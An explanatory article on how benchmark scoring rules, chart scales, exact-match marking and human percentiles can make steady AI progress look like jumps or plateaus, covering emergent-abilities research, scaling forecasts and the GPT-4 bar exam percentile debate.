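# How benchmark scores and chart scales distort the apparent pace of AI progress

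## How a steady trend can look like a jump or a plateau

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and its result is usually the percentage that a system gets right. When plotted by date, these percentages tend to stay near the bottom of the chart, rise steeply for a while and then level off near the top. Steady progress can produce this curve simply because a percentage has to stay between 0 and 100, whatever happens to the underlying ability. The curve may also reflect a real change of pace, in which systems made little headway, broke through and then ran into diminishing returns.

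The difference matters in debates about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative ability. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from a fast but continuous one. The shape of past curves is part of the evidence for choosing between them, but a jump that comes from the chart doesn't support either.

### A system that improves by one unit a year

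Take an imaginary system whose ability at some skill rises by exactly one unit a year for eight years, from −4 to +4. Nobody can observe the ability itself, which is why statisticians call it latent; they infer it from scores. To do so they assume a curve, the link function, that gives the expected score at each level of ability. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

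Here θ is the system's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how steeply the score rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its approach underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score for AI models.

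With the difficulty at 0, the steady system produces these scores on two benchmarks that differ only in discrimination:

| Year | Ability | Score (discrimination 1) | Gain in points | Score (discrimination 3) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | | below 0.01% | |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 0.25% | 0.23 |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 4.7% | 4.5 |
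| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 50.0% | 45.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 95.3% | 45.3 |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 99.75% | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 99.99% | 0.23 |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | above 99.99% | 0.01 |

The system's ability rises by one unit every year, but its score on the gentler benchmark rises unevenly. The score goes from 2% to 27% in the first three years, gains 46 points in the next two, and gains another 25 in the last three. Someone writing in year 4 could accurately say that the yearly gain had grown eightfold since year 1, and someone writing in year 8 that it had fallen back to its year 1 level.

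On the steeper benchmark, the same steady progress looks like a jump. The system scores just under 5% after three years and above 95% two years later. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) describes this effect for single questions, where a small change in ability can bring a big change in the response if discrimination is high. For a whole benchmark, Ho and colleagues link the slope to how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. A system that can solve a few of fifty about equally hard problems will soon solve nearly all of them, but its score will climb slowly if the problems range from school exercises to open research. A marking rule that gives no credit for nearly correct answers may steepen the curve further.

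Real differences in ability no longer show up near a test's floor, the lowest score it can register, or its ceiling, the highest. Ho and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. The later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The floor and ceiling aren't always 0% and 100%. Random guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average, and errors in a benchmark's answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100%.

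Scores on real tests also move in larger steps than those in the table. The smallest possible step, called the granularity, is two points on a test of fifty problems. On such a test, the steady system at the higher discrimination would be expected to solve about 0, 0, 0, 2, 25, 48, 50, 50 and 50 problems in successive years, so the first two years of improvement don't show up in the score. Wide gaps between measurements can also hide gradual progress. If nobody tests a system in year 4, the record goes straight from 5% to 95%. Such gaps are normal in a frontier series, the record of best scores so far, because it changes only when somebody releases a model that sets a new record.

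### Order and distance

The example assumes that a unit of ability is the same amount at −4 as at +3. Whether a measure has this property depends on its type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing what they represent. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length, so Stevens held that researchers should use only statistics that come out the same under every legitimate version of a scale.

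An ordinal scale shows which of two systems is better but not by how much, so any renumbering that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, so you can change only the zero point and the size of the unit. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal after conversion to Fahrenheit. Stevens's table, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists Celsius as an interval scale and raw scores, street numbers and the hardness of minerals as ordinal scales.

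Claims about the pace of progress compare differences between scores. "This year's gain was twice last year's" is either true or false on an interval scale, but on an ordinal scale anyone can make it true by stretching the upper part of the range, or false by squeezing it.

The choice to fit a latent ability is itself an assumption, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position*. A plain percentage treats every question as equally informative, whereas under item response theory two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates if the questions they fail differ in discrimination. Researchers also disagree about the spacing of these estimates, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes. Some hold that the fitted scale has real units, because it is meaningful to say that one student's odds of answering a class of questions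 correctly are twice another's. Others reply that any transformation that keeps the order gives an equally valid model.

This is a strong reply. If we replace the ability θ in the example with e^θ and adjust the link function to match, the new model predicts exactly the same scores. But ability now multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of rising by one unit, so progress that looked steady now accelerates. The example assumes that progress is steady, and no number of benchmark scores could prove or refute that assumption without some further reason to prefer one scale.

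*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that reasonable scales can disagree in practice about the pace of change. The study fits an ability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores and uses it to estimate how fast the price of AI falls at constant ability. Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones. A check flagged six of the ten for possible contamination, meaning that the questions may have been in the models' training data, so Zhu refitted the scale without those six. The ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But when the ability estimates were treated as exact, the estimated yearly fall in price went from about 59% to about 32%. Under the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had chosen in advance, it went from about 40% to 29%, a change that could be chance. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license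 claims about levels or increments".

Another response is to measure difficulty in units that don't come from the scores. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) grades pattern-finding problems by the computational effort of searching for the solution, measured in bits, where each extra bit doubles the search. This scale has a true zero and doesn't depend on which systems pass, but it does depend on the language model used as the reference machine for measuring effort. The main supporting result so far is a rank correlation of −0.79 between the bits and the performance of twelve models, which is evidence that the scale puts problems in the right order of difficulty but little evidence that the distances between them are right.

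### Years of previous progress

A discontinuity is a step much larger than the earlier trend predicts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for discontinuities in the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), to help judge whether one is likely in AI. It measured each in years of progress at the previous rate, which seems to avoid the trouble with units. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the trend was two units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity and a hundred or more as a large one.

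Jumps in ships, bridges and benchmarks can be compared in years of earlier progress, but not in points. The number of years depends on the assumed earlier trend, however, and that trend depends on the scale. On the steep benchmark, the steady system's score rose by an average of 1.6 points a year over the first three years. If that trend is treated as linear, the gain of 45.3 points in year 4 equals about 29 years of progress in one, a discontinuity of 28 years. Over the same three years, the score also multiplied by about 20 a year. If the trend is treated as exponential, the system fell slightly behind it in year 4, when the score multiplied by only 10.5. In units of ability, the system was exactly on trend, so the discontinuity is zero.

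Treating a trend as exponential amounts to drawing it on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so a quantity that grows by a constant factor makes a straight line. Such an axis suits quantities without an upper limit. Something that doubles every year for eight years makes half of its total rise in the last year, which looks like a sudden jump on an ordinary axis. A percentage score has an upper limit, so a logarithmic axis straightens the bottom of its curve but flattens the top. In the example, the score grew by a factor of about 17 a year until year 5, when it rose by 45 points but less than doubled. A reader of the logarithmic chart would conclude that progress had collapsed that year.

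AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that classifying trends takes judgement. Its researchers expected trends to be linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, treated curves that did not bend upward as linear, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. By these rules, they would probably fit an exponential to the steep benchmark and find no jump. With only fifty problems, though, the first three scores are all zero, and zero multiplied by any growth factor is still zero. That leaves the linear trend, under which there is again a jump of more than thirty years. As a safeguard, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was well enough established for the new point to be a clear departure, and three zeros followed by a 4% would hardly qualify.

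The choice of trend also makes a large difference in real data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships. AI Impacts puts the lead at 11 or 13 years, depending on the measure of size, if the trend is hyperbolic, which steepens faster than an exponential one. For AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, the group tested the share of images that a system labelled wrongly, the logarithm of that share and its inverse. None showed a discontinuity of more than ten years. Agreement across several scales is stronger evidence than a result on one, although the trend before AlexNet consisted of two years of contest results.

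### What log-odds can repair

For scores between 0% and 100% there is a better transformation than the plain logarithm. The log-odds, or logit, of a score p (written as a proportion) is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and it exactly undoes the logistic curve. A score of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 4. Applied to the exact scores behind the table, it turns the gentle benchmark back into a straight line from −4 to +4. The steep one also becomes a straight line, from −12 to +12, and the leap disappears.

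The two lines have different slopes, however, even though the system improved at the same rate in both. Scores on a single benchmark cannot distinguish a fast-improving system from a steep test. Ho and colleagues face the same ambiguity across many benchmarks, because their model fits equally well if every slope is multiplied by a constant and every ability and difficulty is divided by it. They fix the scale arbitrarily by giving WinoGrande a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. They also warn that several benchmarks reaching their ceilings in quick succession may be a misleading sign of acceleration, because the raw scores do not show how steep the benchmarks are or how their difficulties compare.

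A more serious limit is that log-odds straighten the curve only if the link function is logistic. Suppose the score rises in a straight line with ability, from 10% to 90% in eight equal yearly steps. The log-odds then rise by 0.81 in the first year, by 0.41 in each of the two middle years and by 0.81 again in the last, so steady progress appears to slow down and then speed up. This alternative is plausible. When Ho and colleagues replaced their logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic, so their data do not show which curve is right.

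Guessing causes a similar distortion. If the steady system guesses on four-option questions when it does not know the answer, its score starts near 25% instead of near 0%. On the benchmark with discrimination 1, the log-odds of the raw score then rise by 0.11 in the first year and by 0.99 in the last, nine times as much, even though the system improves at a constant rate. An analyst who knows the guessing level can remove this distortion by measuring the score from that level upward before taking log-odds. A benchmark with 5% of its answers marked wrongly has a maximum score of 95%, so the log-odds cannot pass about 2.9 even if the system keeps improving.

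Log-odds also magnify noise at both ends. An error of one point shifts them by 0.04 when the score is 50% and by about 0.5 when it is 2% or 98%. Chance fluctuations in the score are smaller near the ends, but not by enough to cancel this effect. On a test of fifty independent problems, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.3 at a score of 50% and 1.0 at 98%, which equals a year of progress for the imaginary system. Ho and colleagues find this problem in the newest benchmarks, where few models yet do well. Most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve, so the difficulty estimates are much less certain, and the team suspects that they are too high.

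At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, so an analyst has to drop such scores or move them inward. Zhu moves them by 0.001, which sets the extremes at about −6.9 and +6.9. The size of this adjustment has little effect in a study that pools thousands of scores. Halving it changed Zhu's main estimate of the yearly fall in log price from 0.50 to 0.49. It matters far more for the curve of a single benchmark that ends in a perfect score. On a test of fifty problems, a system that goes from 49 correct answers to 50 moves from 3.9 to 6.9 in log-odds, about the same distance as from 50% to 95%. Halving the adjustment increases the gain from that last problem from 3.0 to 3.7.

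## Emergent abilities: when all-or-nothing marking produces a jump

In 2022, language models seemed to be gaining some skills all at once as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do, and argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they were right, a larger model might acquire a dangerous skill without warning, and forecasters could infer little about the speed of a takeoff from smooth growth in computing power.

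The horizontal axis of the emergence charts shows the computation used to train each model, in floating-point operations (FLOP), rather than time. The axis is logarithmic, so a rise that looks almost vertical can span a tenfold increase in computation. One chart covers adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, which both came in several sizes, scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). LaMDA's rose sharply at 10^23 FLOP, in the version with 68 billion.

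Another chart shows Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than guessing. The GPT-3 team suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and without that kind of redesign. It scored above chance, which no one could have predicted by extending the flat line.

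Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the later objection, warning that a marking rule that demands a long, exact answer can make small, compounding gains look like a sudden one. They re-examined six of the jumps from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and found that among the smaller models, the probability given to correct answers rose with model size while scores stayed near chance. But they thought marking could explain only part of the pattern, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and partial credit doesn't arise.

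### Ten tokens in a row

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, worked out what happens when every token has to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of n tokens right with probability p^n. For ten tokens this gives:

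| Chance of getting a token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per token removes three errors per answer, but its score rises by only 11 points. Going from 80% to 95% removes half as many errors and adds 49 points. The last column approximates token edit distance, another way of marking the same answers, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each one. This distance falls in proportion to the error rate, so steady improvement appears as a steady decline.

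Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with scale through the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss on a token is −ln p, which is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows as p falls. In many experiments the average loss falls smoothly, as a power of model size. Suppose it starts at 0.8 in the smallest model of a family and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Five models, each ten times larger than the last, would then answer 0.03%, 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61% of ten-token questions correctly. Accuracy here is e^(−10 × loss), so its negative logarithm goes 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, halving at every step like the loss. Plotting the log-odds of accuracy would make the same family's progress appear to slow down, because the relationship between loss and accuracy isn't logistic.

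The formula implies that longer answers should "emerge" at larger model sizes. Wei and colleagues' list fits this. GPT-3 managed three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters, but four- and five-digit sums only at 175 billion. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a model that forgets to carry a digit may well get the next one wrong too. Still, the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

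It does not cover the classification tasks, however. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. A model earns the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability, so on a two-option question, raising that option's probability from 49% to 51% raises the mark from 0 to 1. A whole test's score jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, which resembles the condition that Ho and colleagues give for a steep benchmark. The Brier score is a continuous alternative that measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better.

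### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models they could query, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact-match marking, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers showed the familiar jump. When the researchers marked the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. They then applied exact-match marking to a larger set of questions and found that all four models scored above chance, with accuracy falling roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

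Four models are too few to say much about whether performance improves smoothly with size, especially as the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next. But whatever the shape of the curve, the extra questions showed that the smaller models had some ability at these sums that the earlier tests did not detect.

For the second test, the team looked for jumps under the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, using a statistic that divides the total change in score by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the metrics showed any. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice mark accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This percentage alone doesn't prove much, because a popular metric would account for many of the jumps in any case. It is stronger evidence because BIG-bench often scores the same task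 by several metrics, and the others showed no jump. On tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped under the multiple-choice mark, the jump disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score.

A few jumps could also occur by chance. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and ten families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 possible curves.

Finally, the team deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained one set of networks to compress and rebuild small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team counted only the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, some cutoffs made the ability to rebuild images seem to appear suddenly. In another set, trained to classify handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the score jumped when the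 team gave credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

These tests show that all-or-nothing marking is enough to produce a jump in scores, so such a jump isn't by itself evidence of a jump inside the model. The tests don't rule out abrupt changes in models as well, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some emergent abilities may be genuine. Exact match can also still be the right measure for a task. For example, a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless.

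### Success rates too small for the test

The GPT-3 experiment with extra questions shows how a short test can create a false jump. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about 0.1% of ten-token answers right. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). With 1,000 questions it will score zero 37% of the time, and the test needs about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. A chart may therefore show zero for several models in a row even though the success rate grows tenfold from each model to the next.

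Researchers can also measure low success rates by giving the model many attempts at each question. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, call their version PassUntil. They sample answers to a question until one or two pass or they reach a set limit, such as 100,000 attempts, then divide passes by attempts. This keeps the original standard of success, unlike a change of metric. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

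Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters. They found that the small models had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and that the rates rose steadily with size. They then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how the 2.4-billion-parameter one would do. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987% for the first series, and the model achieved 5.990%. This was the best of four forecasts. For the second series, they predicted 4.40% on HumanEval against an actual 4.28%, and 0.31% on a test of guessing film titles from emoji against an actual 0.26%, about a fifth too high. The forecasts were also short extrapolations, since the target model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to predict it.

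OpenAI had already attempted a much longer extrapolation, described in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before it finished training GPT-4, the company registered a forecast of the model's success on HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It took the negative logarithm of the success rate on each problem, averaged it over a group of problems, and found that this average fell approximately as a power of training computation. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one plotted, and almost as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

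The method works only on problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in a large number of attempts, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It can therefore predict how a weak ability will grow, but not the arrival of an ability that small models lack altogether, which is what Wei and colleagues meant by emergence. OpenAI also reported that models had been getting worse with size on a test called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

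### Breaks that remain under finer scores

Even with PassUntil, Hu and colleagues found curves that compounding errors can't explain. If the loss on every token falls at the same rate, the logarithm of −ln(success rate) falls in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. They examined eight tasks in which a model must pick up odd patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them the line bent downward, so progress accelerated with size. On the other three, the curves were incomplete because one or two of the smallest models never succeeded. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps that improve at different rates bends the line upward, because the step that improves most slowly eventually limits the success rate of the whole answer.

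They suggest that a network may contain several circuits (groups of components), each able to solve the task alone. A circuit that starts out worse but improves faster would then take over in larger models. The idea comes from research on grokking, in which a network goes from chance to near-perfect performance on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples. According to one explanation, a circuit that generalises displaces one that memorises. A curve that models two circuits fits the data better than the standard curve, but it has four adjustable parameters instead of two, and each task had only 20 questions. The group calls its check of the hypothesis superficial.

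*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides firmer evidence of a real break. It plots scores against pretraining loss, a model's average prediction error on the general text from which it first learns, instead of against model size. The researchers trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

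On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct next token. The four benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from mathematics to law), C-Eval (a Chinese counterpart to MMLU), GSM8K (school-level maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

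All-or-nothing marking might explain the flat stretch for the maths problems, which require an exact answer, but it doesn't explain the one for the exams. When Du and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice mark with the probability of the correct option, the break stayed at about the same loss. Having too few questions doesn't explain it either, because MMLU's test set has 14,042, which makes the standard error of a score near 25% less than 0.4 points.

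The Brier score did improve a little before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain that a model can improve its score without getting any better at identifying the correct answer. If the correct answers to a set of four-option questions are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always chooses A with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both are guessing, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence of ability. Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps disappear. Assuming that the published figures are averages over the options, they conclude that only the largest model did better than guessing. If so, the smooth curves show the smaller models approaching the guessing level, and the ability still appears only in the largest model.

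Du and colleagues found that the curve bends upward at the threshold and scores then climb gradually, so anyone who tests often enough can watch the ability grow. This supports Wei and colleagues' claim that an ability's appearance can't be predicted from earlier scores, but it gives much less support to the idea that the ability arrives all at once. The threshold isn't tied to size, since a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the training text and on how the developers split it into tokens, so other developers can't simply look for the same number in their own models.

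### Why a smooth token score can mislead

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar view of multiple-choice tests to the mirage paper, whose three authors were part of the larger group behind the new study. To find out why scores on these tests are so hard to predict, the group traced how token probabilities become a final mark in five families of models. A language model spreads its probability over everything it could write next, but only the listed options count towards the mark. Their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%, and the answer is marked correct if the right option has the highest probability. The result therefore depends on the wrong options as much as on the right one.

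Suppose a small model gives the correct option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 2% and the closest wrong option 1%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The probability of the correct option has risen fivefold, and a chart of the loss would show clear progress, but the small model gets the question right and the larger one gets it wrong. To predict the mark, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

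The group measured how closely each question's score followed training computation within a family of models. On the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the correct option's probability. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, that fell to about 40% of questions. Marking answers simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Switching to the Brier score didn't restore it, because the rescaling had already removed information.

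The 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo described performance under continuous metrics as smooth and predictable. The later work qualifies this by showing that performance on multiple-choice tests can still be hard to predict, even with a continuous metric.

### Training the same model many times

Researchers who study scale usually train one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used small networks so that they could train many of each size. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers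 and one that mostly failed.

With the same training data and settings, some random seeds produced a smooth curve across model sizes and others an abrupt one. Zhao and colleagues explain this by the share of successful runs, which grew gradually with size. Suppose 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of runs succeed at four successive sizes. The average score then rises steadily. But for someone who trains only one model of each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by two successes, which looks like a jump.

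Exact-match marking didn't cause this split, because the networks still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Successful runs did first appear abruptly as size increased, at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead. A typical run succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one network per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

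They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They randomised the last layers of finished models, rather than training from scratch, and trained them again on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached about 25% or more. The smaller model's split also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001).

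The runs near 0% had failed to produce answers in the required format. Part of the jump therefore comes from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, and Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden gains on MMLU to this. Learning the format probably does not fully explain the threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

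Zhao and colleagues argue that their results challenge both sides of the debate. An individual model may either learn a skill or fail to, whatever the metric, which counts against the view that continuous metrics make every jump disappear. But there may be no fixed size at which models gain the skill, only a chance of learning it that rises with size. If this also holds for the largest systems, part of a record-setting model's jump could come from a lucky training run. The experiments can't show whether it does, because they used small networks and partly retrained models, and repeating a frontier training run 80 times would be enormously expensive.

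### How far ahead forecasts hold

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls emergent abilities one of the most interesting effects of scale, and adds that their suddenness is still contested. Researchers have recently shifted some of their attention from whether the jumps are real to how far ahead anyone can forecast them.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested this on Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave the models 128 problems from GSM8K, with many attempts at each, and tried to predict the success of the model trained with the most computation from the results of those trained with less. They used a curve like OpenAI's, with an added constant for errors that more computation would not remove. For success within one attempt or within 100, the forecasts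 became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target model's computation. For success within 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models trained with at least about 1/30.

The group also tried to predict success from the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. The parameters of this curve settled much earlier, with models that used up to 100,000 times less computation than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate overall. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 had extrapolated across at least a 1,000-fold increase in computation, but only for problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally.

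## Bar exams, programming contests and chess: progress measured against people

Ranking a model against people can make a steady gain look like a leap, just as all-or-nothing marking can. Developers often report an exam result as a percentile, the share of human candidates who scored lower. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth.

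On most exams, people's scores bunch around the average. Suppose they follow a bell curve, and a model starts three standard deviations below the average (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread). If it gains one standard deviation a year, its percentile each year is 0.1, 2, 16, 50, 84, 98 and 99.9. It overtakes 68% of the candidates in the two middle years, but only about 2% in the first year and 2% in the last. However much it improves after that, it can overtake only the remaining 0.1%. Plotted over time, its percentile follows the same S shape as a benchmark score, but the steepness depends on how similar the candidates are, so the curve for the same exam papers would change with a different group of candidates.

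### The bar exam

The Uniform Bar Examination awards up to 200 points for multiple-choice questions and up to 200 for written answers. GPT-4 got 158 and 140, a total of 298. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the total as 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and their colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, provided the percentile.

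The 90th-percentile figure was a rough estimate, because the exam's national organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the likely source to charts from Illinois, which put GPT-4's score near the 90th percentile only for the exam held each February. Most people who sit that exam have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers sat it.

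Martínez compared GPT-4 with three other groups. A second Illinois chart covered the July candidates. For first-time candidates across the country, he assumed a bell curve around an average of 287.6 and worked out its spread from New York's pass rate. For people who had passed, he cut this curve off at 270, the most common pass mark. The percentiles for a given exam score differ widely:

| Exam score | February candidates | July candidates | First-time candidates | Those who passed |
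|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 240 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 260 | 44 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 340 | above 99 | 99 | 93 | 90 |

GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-timers and the 45th of those who passed. Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-timers, which corresponds to a score of roughly 215. GPT-4 therefore scored about 83 points higher, with just under three-quarters of the maximum compared with just over half for GPT-3.5. This is a large improvement, more than two standard deviations among first-time candidates.

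The choice of comparison group can change which of two gains looks larger. Suppose one candidate improves from 220 to 300 and another from 290 to 370. Among February candidates, the first rises by 85 percentile points and the second by about 14, but among those who passed, the first rises by 48 and the second by 68. Percentiles also can't show which exam a model has improved on most. Martínez notes that GPT-4's reported gain over GPT-3.5 was 80 percentile points on the bar exam but only 40 on the LSAT, the law school admission test. That doesn't mean it improved twice as much on bar questions, since the two exams have different candidates and GPT-3.5 may have started at a different place among them.

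Small changes in the test conditions also have a large effect on percentiles in the crowded middle of the score range. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was simply told to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given sample questions and answers and a more carefully written prompt. On this half of the exam, that gain of less than nine percentage points moved it from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of those who passed.

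Bar exam organisers convert the number of correct answers into a scaled score, so equal gains in points may not mean equal gains in legal ability. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubts its score for the written half. Katz and colleagues, who marked the written answers, did not use the official marking guide or report any training as bar examiners. They compared the answers with successful ones from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, Katz and colleagues reject Martínez's conclusion about GPT-4's percentile.

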